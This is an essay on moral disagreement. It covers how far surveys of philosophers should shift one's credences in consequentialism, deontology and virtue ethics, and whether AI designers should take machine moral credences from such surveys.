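Antti Kauppinen develops this reply in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* He accepts that the experiments are a reason for concern, but argues that they leave out how philosophers use cases. Philosophers compare pairs of cases that differ in only one respect to test a particular principle. For instance, the doctrine of double effect seems to explain why one may switch the trolley but not push the man. To test this explanation, Thomson invented a case in which the side track loops back toward the five, so that the trolley will stop only if it hits the man on the loop. Many people think that one may still turn the trolley, although this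 seems to use the man's death as a means. If they are right, the case counts against the doctrine.

In Kauppinen's account, philosophers also reject some of their initial verdicts because well-supported principles count against them, and revise others when colleagues object. A scientist's first instrument reading can be noisy too, but the noise does little harm if other scientists repeat the measurement.

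Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen argue that philosophers do not rely on intuitions about cases at all, but give arguments for their verdicts. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, calls the idea that philosophers have expert intuitions "largely a myth", but has some sympathy with their view. If they are right, he says, the experiments have little relevance to what philosophers do. He also recommends that philosophers always argue for their verdicts, even when they have strong intuitions.

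Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite independent evidence that philosophers are skilled in argument. In one study, philosophers did better than other people on problems with tempting wrong answers. In another, philosophy graduate students were much better than several comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence.

The reply is more convincing as a defence of published work, in which a verdict has to survive years of criticism, than as a defence of the premises philosophers start from. If a philosopher defends a verdict about the loop case by appeal to a principle, someone will ask what supports the principle, and eventually the answer is often that it fits our verdicts about other cases. Criticism from colleagues removes errors that some of them do not share, but not errors that all of them make. Weinberg and colleagues make a related point about training. A chess player who misjudges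 a position soon loses the game, while a philosopher who misjudges a moral case gets no comparable correction.

### What unstable verdicts mean for credences

Unstable verdicts weaken the case for a moral theory only to the extent that people accept the theory because of those verdicts. Someone who became a utilitarian because suffering seems equally bad whoever it happens to does not need to rely on verdicts about trolley cases. Unstable verdicts are a bigger problem for someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect mainly because it fits the switch and footbridge cases.

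This instability supports utilitarianism less than it might seem to, even though utilitarians have often rejected intuitions about cases as evidence. In the 2015 study, the average rating for pushing the man shifted by only 0.3 points, while the rating for switching shifted by a full point. Critics of utilitarianism appeal mainly to the judgement that pushing is wrong, which is the more stable of the two. Judgements about whether switching is any better are less stable, which is a problem for people who want a principle that separates the two cases.

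Whether the errors cancel out also matters. As with students who adopt their teachers' theories, an influence that pushes people toward different theories only shrinks the true theory's lead, but one that pushes them all toward the same false theory can make that theory the most popular.

Varying the order of questions in a survey produces mostly harmless errors, because it pushes different respondents in different directions. Teaching could do more harm by pushing most philosophers in the same direction. If nearly every ethics course introduced the switch case before the footbridge case, students would be more likely to see a sharp moral difference between the two, and perhaps more likely to become deontologists. A survey of the profession could not detect this effect, because nearly all respondents would have learned the cases in the same order.

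Even perfectly stable verdicts would not have shown that philosophers are right, since they could all be applying the same false theory. The experiments therefore do not measure philosophers' reliability, and how much they should change someone's estimate of it depends on the initial estimate. Someone who assumed that philosophers see moral questions much more clearly than other people should lower their estimate a good deal, but someone who already put philosophers' reliability at 0.36, only slightly better than guessing, has less reason to change it.

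## How far a survey should move someone with a view of their own

Someone who already favours one moral theory has to combine their own assessment of the arguments with how philosophers' answers divide. Their own impression is the credence they would have based on the arguments alone, while their all-things-considered credence also takes into account what other people believe. For example, someone might have a credence of 0.70 in consequentialism based on the arguments, but settle on a lower figure because they know that most philosophers do not accept it.

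A person should act on their all-things-considered credence. But when a group pools its views, its members should report their own impressions, because pooling credences already adjusted for others' views would count some opinions more than once.

### The mixing rule

The simplest way to get from one credence to the other is a weighted average:

new credence = (1 − w) × own credence + w × poll value

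The weight w runs from 0, for someone who ignores the poll, to 1, for someone who adopts its result. A person might have a credence of 0.70 in consequentialism when the poll value is 0.32, consequentialism's share in 2020 among philosophers who supported exactly one theory. Their new credence is 0.51 if w is 0.5 and about 0.40 if w is 0.8. It falls below 0.5 once w exceeds about 0.53.

The person's credences in the other theories change too. If they began with 0.20 in deontology and 0.10 in virtue ethics, a w of 0.5 raises those credences to 0.25 and 0.24, more than doubling the one in virtue ethics.

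The choice of w matters more than the choice of poll value. Splitting combined answers and keeping a fourth category for the rest gives a poll value of 0.26 for consequentialism. Using that value at w = 0.5 lowers the result only from 0.51 to 0.48. With the original poll value, raising w from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the result from 0.62 to 0.40.

One can read w as the probability a person assigns to their own assessment of the arguments being worthless, in which case the poll would be their best remaining guide. If that probability is 0.2, the laws of probability give them 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.62, which is the mixing rule with w = 0.2. So anyone who picks a w is estimating how likely they are to have misjudged the arguments, compared with the philosophers who answered.

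### Equal weight

Philosophers have mostly discussed such weights through cases of two people who disagree. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines that you watch a horse race with a friend you have always considered as good a judge as you are. You think horse A won and your friend thinks horse B did. Elga argues that you should consider your friend as likely to be right as you are, which corresponds to a w of 0.5. David Christensen has defended a similar view.

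Elga argues that giving your own view more weight than that of a friend you consider an equally good judge leads to absurdity. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever the two of you disagreed. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times and your friend about 30. You would then have excellent evidence that you were the better judge, without having checked any of the results.

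The equal weight view implies that someone with many peers should give their own opinion little weight. Elga considers the complaint that, on this view, one might as well settle controversial questions by poll. He accepts that if you really have 99 peers who have judged a question independently, their opinions should far outweigh yours.

The PhilPapers respondents did not judge independently, but that helps less than one might expect. If their answers are worth only ten independent opinions, and each of those is as good as the reader's own, then w is 10/11, or 0.91, and a credence of 0.70 in consequentialism falls to 0.35. (Elga does not recommend simple averaging in every case. If 99 people get the same answer to a sum, you should become extremely confident in it, even if none of them was. Averaging is less misleading when opinion is as divided as it is here.)

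So the view is very demanding for anyone who counts the respondents as peers. In Elga's sense, you count someone as a peer on a question if, setting aside your own reasoning about it, you would expect both of you to be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed. In an example of Christensen's, two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates $28 each while the other calculates $280. The first can reasonably trust their own answer, because they would have said beforehand that a friend whose answer looked absurd had probably made a mistake.

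Elga thinks people seldom count their opponents as peers on contested moral questions. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so even when she sets aside her own view on abortion, she does not expect Beth to be right about it. If Ann also sets aside all the connected questions, Elga thinks there is no longer any fact about how good a judge she takes Beth to be, and the equal weight view implies nothing about her case.

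This explains why the view does not require people to suspend judgement on everything controversial, but it makes the view less useful for setting w, because a dispute about moral theory is connected to nearly every other question in ethics. A convinced utilitarian facing a convinced Kantian may well be in Ann's position, and a consequentialist who counts only other consequentialists as peers will find that their peers in the survey agree with them.

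Most people with a credence of 0.70 are not so far from their opponents. They share many moral beliefs with philosophers who favour other theories, and can use these to judge whether those philosophers are generally sensible. Elga accepts that when a disagreement is no deeper than this, the other side's opinion should carry significant weight. He also thinks his view requires much more deference than most people show.

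### Total evidence and steadfast views

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence people started with. Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one reaches a credence of 0.8 in a hypothesis while the other reaches 0.2. The equal weight view implies that both should move to 0.5, even if 0.2 was the right response to the evidence. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who judged the evidence correctly should move as far as the person who misjudged it.

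He adds a case in which both people are wrong. The evidence supports a credence of only 0.3, but one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they meet and follow the equal weight view, both settle on 0.8 and the view counts them as reasonable, which makes a reasonable belief too easy to acquire.

On Kelly's total evidence view, what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and who believes what, so even someone who has reasoned correctly cannot ignore everyone else. A mathematician who has found a genuine proof should become less confident in it if one colleague after another independently declares it unsound, because the mathematician cannot be certain that they are wrong.

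Kelly also accepts that peers' opinions count for more as their number grows, and that with enough of them the original evidence hardly matters. On his view, then, how far a survey should move someone depends on whether its respondents are worth ten independent opinions or a thousand. If they are worth ten, the arguments can still support a credence far from the survey result.

Kelly's view does not yield a number for how far the person with 0.70 should move, because that depends partly on whether 0.70 was a good response to the arguments, which they can hardly check. Kelly replies that people who reason well have some awareness of having done so, even if they cannot be sure. This is plausible for a proof but less so for a choice between moral theories, where able people on every side feel that they have reasoned well.

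Others defend views close to equal weight. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* does so against Kelly. *A Higher-Order Approach to Disagreement* (2017) proposes a "variably equal weight view", on which the weight depends on the evidence about how well people have judged. For example, someone who has just learned that they misunderstood Kant would have a reason to raise w.

Defenders of steadfast views think that people may sometimes keep their original opinion, so that w can be close to 0. One defence is that the same evidence may permit a range of credences. If 0.70 and 0.65 are both reasonable responses to the arguments, and the two people who hold them know this, neither seems to have a reason to change on meeting the other. Kelly finds this plausible, and it seems especially plausible in ethics, since nobody can show that the arguments support a credence of exactly 0.37. But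 the range would have to be very wide to include both a credence of 0.70 in consequentialism and a convinced Kantian's credence in it.

Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, from a discussion of a book on disagreement, says steadfast views are attractive because they let people trust themselves and keep others from overruling how things seem to them. But it adds that defenders of these views often end up claiming that they have private evidence or that the other side is systematically misled, in which case the disagreement was never between peers.

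The equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, as Brian Weatherson points out, and able philosophers reject it, so its supporters should presumably be less than certain of it. Someone who can't decide between a w of 0.9 and a w of 0.2 might compromise by using the average, 0.55, which reflects their uncertainty and lowers a credence of 0.70 to 0.49.

### Counting the same arguments twice

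A philosopher's answer can be evidence that there are good arguments the reader has not met, and evidence of how an able person judges arguments the reader already knows. A reader who has never studied ethics gets both kinds of evidence from a survey, but one who has read Kant, Sidgwick and Hursthouse gets mostly the second.

If the well-read person uses the same w as the beginner, they count some evidence twice. Suppose a friend recommends a restaurant after reading a review that you have also read. You learn how your friend took the review, but you don't get a second report on the food. Similarly, suppose the footbridge case is one of the main reasons many philosophers reject consequentialism. Someone who has already lowered their credence in consequentialism because of that case should not lower it again by the full amount because those philosophers reject it.

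This is a reason for the well-read person to use a lower w, but not 0. They can still use the survey to check their own judgement, as Kelly's mathematician did with colleagues' reactions. If they found the case for consequentialism overwhelming, and most people who know the same arguments did not, they may have missed a weakness in it.

A related mistake is to mix in other people's opinions more than once. Suppose someone's reading of the arguments alone would support a credence of 0.80 in consequentialism. They hear that most philosophers do not accept it, and drop to 0.70. Later they see the survey and apply a w of 0.5, which gives 0.51. If they had mixed only once, starting from 0.80, they would have reached 0.56.

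New arguments create a similar problem. The mixing rule is a form of linear pooling, so the result depends on whether one mixes before or after learning something. Wilson's *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity* raises this kind of difficulty for Elga's framework. Suppose the person whose credence in consequentialism is 0.70 finds an argument that they think is four times as likely to exist if consequentialism is false as if it is true. With a w of 0.5, mixing first lowers their credence to 0.51, and the argument then lowers it to 0.21. If they consider the argument first, their credence falls to 0.37, and mixing then lowers it to 0.34.

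The right order depends on whether the respondents knew the argument. If they did, their answers already reflect it, so the person should consider the argument first and then mix in the poll value. Mixing first would apply the argument to the poll value a second time.

If the philosophers surveyed did not know an argument that you have, their answers do not take it into account. Elga gives the example of a weather forecaster who puts the probability of rain at 5%, unaware that you have been seeding the clouds. You should adopt the probability she would have if you told her about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her. Likewise, a person with a new argument against deontology should ask what philosophers would think once they had heard it. Few people are in this position, since specialists usually already know the arguments that are new to a reader.

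### Walker's argument for disbelieving all three

If one takes a poll at face value and it splits three ways, even the best-supported theory is probably false. The 2020 headcount gives virtue ethics, the best-supported theory, a credence of 0.38. Walker (2022), in *Na-Na, Na-Na, Boo-Boo, the Accuracy of Your Philosophical Beliefs Is Doo-Doo*, uses the 2009 results to argue that philosophers would have more accurate beliefs if they disbelieved all three theories.

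He scores a person +1 for each theory they are right about, −1 for each they are wrong about, and 0 for each on which they suspend judgement. The assumption most favourable to the philosophers of 2009 is that deontology is true, since it had the most support. In that case, the 26 out of every 100 respondents who supported it were right about all three theories and score 3 each. The 24 consequentialists and 18 virtue ethicists were wrong about deontology and about their own theory but right to reject the third, so they score −1 each. The total is 78 − 24 − 18 = 36, an average of 0.53 for these 68 people. Someone who disbelieves all three theories is wrong only about deontology and scores 1.

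The result does not depend on the details of the 2009 survey. If a share s of those who took sides supported the true theory, their average score is 3s − (1 − s), or 4s − 1. That exceeds 1, the score for disbelieving every theory, only if s is more than a half. So if each theory has less than half the support, disbelieving all of them scores higher than the average philosopher who took sides.

Walker tests the assumptions behind this. Disbelieving all three theories scores 3 instead of 1 if some fourth theory is true. It does no better than suspending judgement if errors count twice as much as correct beliefs, and it scores −3 if the three theories are really one theory and that theory is true. Walker doubts that theories often turn out to be the same, because philosophical theories tend to divide rather than merge. He imagines a consequentialist at a conference who finds allies but discovers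 that they disagree with him about what is good. The consequentialist then finds others who agree that only pleasure is good, but they disagree with him about what pleasure is, and he ends up without allies.

Walker's reading of the survey has a weakness. He counts a respondent who leans toward a theory as believing it more likely true than not. But a philosopher with credences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 in three theories might well lean toward the first while thinking it probably false. Most supporters in 2009 only leaned toward their theory, so many of them may already have held the attitude Walker recommends.

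His argument also has limited force against a particular person. A consequentialist's expected score is 4p − 1, where p is the probability that consequentialism is true, and this beats disbelieving all three theories whenever p is above a half. Someone with a credence of 0.70 in consequentialism thinks p is above a half. Walker has shown that most people who take sides like this are wrong, which gives that person good reason to suspect they are wrong too, but how strongly they should suspect it again depends on w.

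Disbelief is too coarse a measure for most decisions. Someone with credences of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 in three theories disbelieves all of them, and so does someone with credences of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, but the two could make quite different choices if they both maximize expected choiceworthiness.

### Whether this is a bad kind of deference

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with taking moral beliefs from other people, even reliable ones. Alison Hills holds that normal adults have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts, though she allows for probable exceptions. Her concern is that deferring does not give them moral understanding. Someone who has only an expert's word that eating meat is wrong may be right, but they do not understand why it is wrong, so they could not explain it or work out whether the same reasons apply to eating oysters.

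In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) replies with an argument from risk. People have a duty, at least other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If an expert is more likely than you to be right, following your own opinion exposes other people to your mistakes. Enoch concludes that deferring is sometimes required, not just permissible, and even admirable. He still thinks something is fishy about moral deference, and tries to explain this without giving up the conclusion.

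The two positions are closer than they look. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* points out that deferring could almost always be the right thing to do and still be worse than coming to know the answer for oneself. Deference can also lead to understanding later. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* treats deference as a necessary part of moral education, and adds that people properly defer on other questions about what they should do, such as etiquette.

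Hills's objection concerns adopting a verdict on someone else's authority, and it applies less clearly to adjusting a credence. A person who raises their credence in virtue ethics from 0.10 to 0.24 has not accepted anyone's word about what to do. They still have to work out what a just or honest person would do, and in doing so they may come to understand virtue ethicists' reasons.

When a survey changes what someone does, they may not fully understand why they should do it. Suppose someone starts giving a large part of their income to charity because a survey raised their credence in a demanding theory from 0.05 to 0.15. They can explain why the theory would require giving, but they can explain why it deserves a credence of 0.15 only by pointing to how many philosophers accept it. This gap in their understanding is smaller than it would be if they gave because a philosopher told them to.

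The objection may show that something is missing from the person's conduct or character, but it does not show that the adjusted credence is less accurate. It is therefore no reason to set w at 0 when estimating which theory is true.

Enoch's argument needs adjusting as well. It requires an expert who is more likely than you to be right, and a divided profession contains no obvious candidate. Adopting the verdict of the most popular theory would not minimise anyone's risk, since that theory is probably false. But the duty to reduce moral risk is a reason to use the most accurate credences one can get. Suppose consequentialism requires killing one person to save ten and the other two theories forbid it. At a credence of 0.70 in consequentialism, killing carries a 0.30 risk of acting wrongly. At 0.40, the risk is 0.60, and refusing is safer. Someone who refuses to consider the survey when it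 might reverse such a decision is being reckless with another person's life. The duty does not settle what w should be, though, because following it requires already knowing which credences are more accurate.

### Two online arguments about moral realism

In two online discussions, writers cited the 2009 survey results as evidence against very low credences in moral realism. About 56% of the target faculty accepted or leaned toward realism, and 28% accepted or leaned toward anti-realism. Whether moral realism is true is a different question from the one about deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, but the reasoning has the same form.

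One writer had put his all-things-considered credence in something like moral realism at between 0.5% and 1%, but on reflection he thought this was too low. He was deeply confused about the topic, and he thought intelligent people who had studied it would on average have a much higher credence. He considered the survey a useful proxy for what such people believed. He suggested that his credence should perhaps be closer to 50%.

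The survey does not measure average credence, but the difference does not matter here. If everyone who supported realism thought it more likely than not, the mean credence was at least 0.28, even if everyone else's was 0. The original figure is hard to defend under the mixing rule. If a person starts at 0.005 and the poll value is 0.56, any w above about 0.01 raises their credence above 1%. To stay below 1%, they have to be about 99% sure that their own reasoning on a question that confuses them is a better guide than the profession's.

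Moving to 50% requires a w of 0.89, which is much harder to justify. The rule also assumes that the person doubts their own judgement. If they trusted it fully and treated the survey as one more piece of evidence, with a result twice as likely if realism is true as if it is false, they would move only from 0.5% to 1%. It is reasonable for him to move further than that because he is confused.

In the other discussion, a philosopher criticized an online community for giving realism a probability near zero. He thought that specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) disagree so much that even they could not justify a confidence below 30% or above 70%. He also could not see how a non-expert could reach even 50% confidence in anti-realism.

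That last claim is too strong. Leaving out "other" answers, a third of the respondents favoured anti-realism. A non-expert whose own credence in anti-realism is 0.90 stays above 0.5 unless w, the weight given to the survey, is more than 0.70. His complaint about people who were 98% confident is much better.

Some replies questioned the poll's value. Among specialists in metaethics, realism led by only 42.5% to 38.2%. One participant also noticed that 87% of philosophers of religion favoured realism, and suspected that belief in God accounted for much of realism's support. He regarded atheism as a sign of good judgement, and offered to bet at three to one that anti-realism would lead among atheist specialists in metaethics.

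Testing experts on a related question is reasonable in principle and close to what Ann does with Beth. Here it seems to make little difference for the profession as a whole. Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* reports that 59% of atheist philosophers in the 2020 survey were realists, compared with 62% of all respondents. The bet was about specialists, so these figures don't settle it.

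Another participant was so confident of anti-realism that he lowered his opinion of philosophers instead. He could not see what it would mean for a moral claim to be simply true, or what experiment could test it. If his only evidence against the philosophers was that they disagreed with him, Elga's horse race rules out this reasoning, but if he had independent grounds for thinking they were confused, his response could be legitimate. Someone largely persuaded by the critics asked what would stop people from using such replies against any experts they chose. A partial safeguard is to choose the test question before looking at how the experts answered the disputed one.

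People also mean different things by "moral realism". One participant in the same discussion argued that moral claims are true or false because "morality" refers to certain things people care about, such as fairness and happiness, and that someone with the same beliefs as his opponent might therefore call themselves a realist. *I think there's enormous variation in what people mean by "moral realism"* goes further and dismisses the term as mostly useless. If many of the 56% meant something as modest as that participant's view, they disagreed with the anti-realists online less than the figures suggest.

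The argument that worked best against these anti-realists does not work against someone with a credence of 0.70 in consequentialism, because 0.70 is not extreme and no rival theory has majority support. It does work against someone with a credence of 0.01 in virtue ethics. The poll value for that theory is 0.38, so even a weight w of 0.1 on the poll would raise their credence to nearly 0.05. They could stay near 0.01 only by giving almost no weight to the judgement of philosophers who have read the same books.

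## Whether AI designers should use such surveys

A designer who builds credences in moral theories into an AI system changes how it treats everyone it deals with, including people who would reject those credences if they knew about them. This is a wider effect than that of someone adjusting their own credences after reading a survey, which changes only how that person acts.

### How a designer's choice differs

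Suppose hospitals don't have enough of a drug. One doctor gives it to the patients likely to gain the most years of life, while another draws lots because she thinks every patient has an equal claim. If every hospital then buys the same AI system to allocate the drug, all patients face the same policy. If that policy is wrong, every hospital makes the same mistake at once, and no doctor is still doing something different that might lead people to question it.

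Copying a system also makes small differences in credence matter more. Few of one person's decisions will depend on whether their credence in a theory is 0.32 or 0.35. A system that makes a million allocations a year will face many decisions that depend on such a difference, and it will decide every case of the same kind in the same way.

The designer also owes other people an explanation. Someone who gives away their own savings can say that it seemed right to them, but a patient who does not get the drug can reasonably expect a better reason. Telling the patient that 21.4% of philosophers supported consequentialism alone in 2020 would hardly help.

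Designers have some advantages over someone standing at a trolley switch, though. They can work through thousands of cases before releasing a system, and they can have it refer hard cases to a person.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three ways of handling moral disagreement when building AI systems. A designer can apply a moral theory and largely ignore the details of the disagreement, look for a compromise between the parties, or treat the disagreement as evidence about what is right, as in the argument from surveys. A designer could use the same survey as a count of votes when seeking a compromise or as evidence about what is right, and it matters a good deal which they intend.

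### Where the proposed machines get their credences

Several researchers have proposed machines that divide their credence among moral theories, but the proposals take those credences from quite different sources. Kyle Bogosian made an early proposal in 2017. According to Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki's *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), he suggested several ways of setting the credences, one of which was to use the rate at which philosophers endorse each theory, as the headcount rule does.

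Takeshita and colleagues built a system that uses the PhilPapers survey, though loosely. They trained a language model separately on examples labelled "utilitarianism", "deontology" and "virtue", and combined the three outputs using a version of expected choiceworthiness. They noted that support for the three theories was roughly equal in 2020, so they gave each the same weight.

Equal weights are a reasonable response to shares this close. The bigger problem is that the survey asked philosophers about consequentialism, while the system's calculations use utilitarianism. Takeshita and colleagues assign consequentialism's share to utilitarianism because utilitarianism is a kind of consequentialism. But many consequentialists are not utilitarians, so this counts support for rival theories as support for utilitarianism.

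The three models are also only loosely based on the theories, as Takeshita and colleagues partly acknowledge. Crowdworkers without special training wrote the examples. For utilitarianism, they judged how well things go for the person in a sentence, not for everyone affected. The virtue model picks whichever of 695 character words best fits an act, and scores the act by whether that word is positive or negative. Even with a perfect survey of philosophers, a designer would not know how much weight to give such a model.

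Takeshita and colleagues report that their system's output agrees to some extent with common-sense morality. This is a slightly odd test, since part of their reason for using moral theories was that common sense may be wrong. They also asked three PhD students in philosophy to compare the system with Delphi, an earlier model trained on everyday moral judgements, and concluded that their system's output can be at least as appropriate as that of existing methods.

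The other proposals do not take their credences from philosophers. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simulated agents on simple versions of the trolley problem. They treat the credences as fixed in advance and suggest taking them from the designer's own beliefs or a survey of "relevant stakeholders". They also suggest exploring how a machine could revise its credences from experience, but it is hard to see what experience would be relevant. A machine could learn that people complain when it breaks a promise, but the complaints would mainly be evidence of what people accept.

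Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, estimate moral views from people's choices. They assume that the moral differences in a society can be described by a small number of classes of people, each with its own moral preferences. They identify the classes and their preferences from data on what people chose, using a statistical method called a latent class choice model. They then use the classes to represent an AI system's moral uncertainty. In their illustration, which TU Delft describes as a world where AI makes transport policy, a morally uncertain system sometimes picks a different policy from a morally certain one.

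This method has two advantages over asking people which theory they favour. Respondents don't have to know what "deontology" means, and their choices, unlike the PhilPapers answers, contain some information about how much each class cares about, say, safety compared with cost. But the classes may not correspond to any moral theory, and the size of a class shows how common its preferences are, not how likely they are to be right.

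Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, also start from the share of a population that endorses each theory, then adjust it to the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. The initial credences, 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, are illustrative and don't come from a survey.

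The robot lacks the time and computing power to predict how many diabetics will need the insulin. For the room on the left, Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the 0.6 credence in utilitarianism by 0.1, which gives 0.06, and keep the credence in deontology at 0.4. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives about 0.13 and 0.87. For the room on the right, where the consequences are clear, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

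A robot that uses different credences for different options can choose an option that is worse according to every theory it considers. In another version of the case, the two theories are act utilitarianism and a mixed theory that normally follows rules. The room on the left scores 1 and 4, and the room on the right scores 0 and 3, so the left is better on both theories. But with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 for the left and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the totals are 2.2 and 2.61, so the robot chooses the room on the right.

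Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. They argue that it shows the limits of ignoring context. A designer could reasonably conclude instead that the adjustment should be made to the scores rather than the credences. The difficulty of predicting the effects of saving the insulin is not evidence that utilitarianism is false, and utilitarians already allow for it by giving uncertain benefits a lower expected value.

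Of these proposals, only the system built by Takeshita and colleagues bases its weights on a survey of philosophers, and it uses the survey only to justify weighting the theories equally. Bogosian suggested using philosophers' endorsement rates directly.

### A decision that changes with the survey

Much could depend on whether designers follow Bogosian's suggestion. Suppose, for example, that a medical AI system has to decide whether to break a patient's confidence to protect several other people. Breaking it scores +10 on consequentialism, −10 on deontology and +1 on virtue ethics, and keeping it scores 0 on all three.

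The 2009 headcount consists of 220 people for consequentialism, 241 for deontology and 169 for virtue ethics, out of 630. Weighting each score by the theory's share gives

(10 × 220 − 10 × 241 + 1 × 169) / 630 ≈ −0.07

so the system should keep the secret. The 2020 counts are 373, 343 and 436 out of 1,152, which give

(10 × 373 − 10 × 343 + 1 × 436) / 1,152 ≈ +0.64

so it should break it. The reversal does not even require a second survey. If three of the deontologists of 2009 had chosen consequentialism, the first result would have been positive too.

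The next table repeats the calculation with other ways of getting credences from the same surveys. The second row uses the earlier guess that philosophers who accept a theory have a credence of 0.8 in it, and those who lean toward it have a credence of 0.5. In the last column, breaking the confidence is much worse according to deontology, at −30.

| Source of the credences | Total if deontology scores −10 | Total if deontology scores −30 |
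|---|---|---|
| 2009, headcount | −0.07 | −7.7 |
| 2009, allowing for people who only leaned | +0.20 | −6.9 |
| 2020, comparable departments, headcount | +0.10 | −7.2 |
| 2020, all respondents, headcount | +0.64 | −5.3 |
| 2020, all respondents, combined answers split | +0.39 | −5.8 |
| Equal credences | +0.33 | −6.3 |

At −10, only the 2009 headcount favours keeping the secret, and accounting for how tentative those philosophers were is enough to reverse that result. At −30, every row favours keeping it by a wide margin.

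With the other two scores fixed, the 2009 headcount favours breaking the confidence if deontology's score is above about −9.8, and the 2020 headcount if it is above about −12.1. The choice of survey therefore matters only if the score is between those two figures. Nobody knows how to measure a deontological objection that precisely, so the score a designer gives deontology is probably a bigger concern than which survey they use.

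### The method of combining theories

The rule for combining the theories can matter more than the survey or the score. The table below applies five rules to the two headcounts.

| Rule | 2009, score −10 | 2020, score −10 | 2009, score −30 | 2020, score −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Keep | Break | Keep | Keep |
| My Favourite Theory | Keep | Break | Keep | Break |
| My Favourite Option | Break | Break | Break | Break |
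| Highest median | Break | Break | Break | Break |
| Scores rescaled to these two options | Break | Break | Break | Break |

As applied here, My Favourite Option treats only the higher-scoring option on each theory as permissible. The probability that breaking the confidence is permissible is then 0.62 with the 2009 credences and 0.70 with the 2020 credences. Under the last three rules, the system would break the confidence whichever survey the designer used.

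The highest median comes from Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. To apply it, one lists an option's scores from lowest to highest, adds up the credences in the theories that gave them, and takes the score at which the total passes a half. For breaking the confidence, that score is always the +1 from virtue ethics, and it would still be +1 if deontology's score were −3,000.

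Szabo and colleagues designed the rule to prevent swamping by a theory with very little credence. In their example, a firefighting robot can save one person it can see, or break into a room where there is a 50% chance of finding four people. Its credences are 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology:

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to save the four | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
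| Save the one | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot has almost all of its credence in utilitarianism, according to which trying to save the four is better. But the deontological scores are so large that the robot saves the one.

Szabo and colleagues call this kind of result fanatical and unacceptable, partly for a democratic reason. In their account, a credence measures how far a society supports a theory, so the robot is ignoring a view that almost everyone holds. The result looks less absurd if credences are probabilities. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 1% chance of collapsing with people on it would close it, even though it would probably stand. People who treat credences as votes therefore have a reason to prefer the median, but people who treat them as probabilities may not share that reason.

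Ecoffet and Lehman worry about a simpler problem, that the size of a score can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If one theory's scores are in units a million times smaller than another's, the same stakes will produce numbers a million times larger. They therefore want each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on its scale, and they test two ways to achieve this.

One voting system represents each theory with a separate sub-agent. Every sub-agent gets the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions over a series of decisions, and the system multiplies those votes by the credence in the sub-agent's theory. Ecoffet and Lehman found that this encourages tactical voting. A sub-agent that only slightly prefers one action may still use all its votes on it, so an action that is no sub-agent's favourite cannot win, even if it would be a good compromise. Raising the stakes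 for one theory may also fail to give it more influence.

Their other method divides each theory's scores by how much those scores typically vary. Ecoffet and Lehman average this variation over the situations the agent is likely to meet, so a theory still has extra influence in a situation where its stakes are unusually high. Takeshita and colleagues measure it over only the options available in the current decision, because it is hard to choose a representative set. When there are just two options, this makes every theory's preference equally strong. In the example of the patient's secret, the +1 from virtue ethics would count as much as the +10 from consequentialism, which explains the last row of the table.

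The same thing happens in models of how to divide a charitable budget. Given the same moral credences and factual beliefs, some rules put at least 75% of the money into global health, while others put as much into animal welfare or into preventing global catastrophes. Adding a project to reduce the use of the worst pest control methods also substantially changed the allocation under the Borda rule, which scores an option by how many others rank below it and above it.

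Credences may still matter, since the modellers mostly compared rules and lists of projects, and lopsided credences would decide the outcome under many rules. But the survey results are not lopsided. For a designer who starts from them, the choice of rule is probably the larger decision, and philosophers have studied it for much less time than the theories themselves.

### Expert opinion and public legitimacy

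A designer who had settled the scores and the rule would still need to justify using philosophers' opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Szabo and colleagues cite him for the worry that a society may not accept a machine that follows a single theory.

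On this view, the PhilPapers respondents are the wrong people to ask. More than half of those who replied in 2020 worked in the United States, and nobody chose the respondents to represent anyone else. If the credences are votes, it is hard to explain why 1,785 philosophers should cast them for several billion people.

Defenders of expertise can reply that the public is sometimes badly wrong. A machine that followed the majority of Georgia's voters in 1850 would have returned escaped slaves to their owners. But a survey of philosophers is a weak safeguard against such mistakes. Aristotle defended slavery, and without an independent check, nobody can show that today's philosophers are free of equally serious errors.

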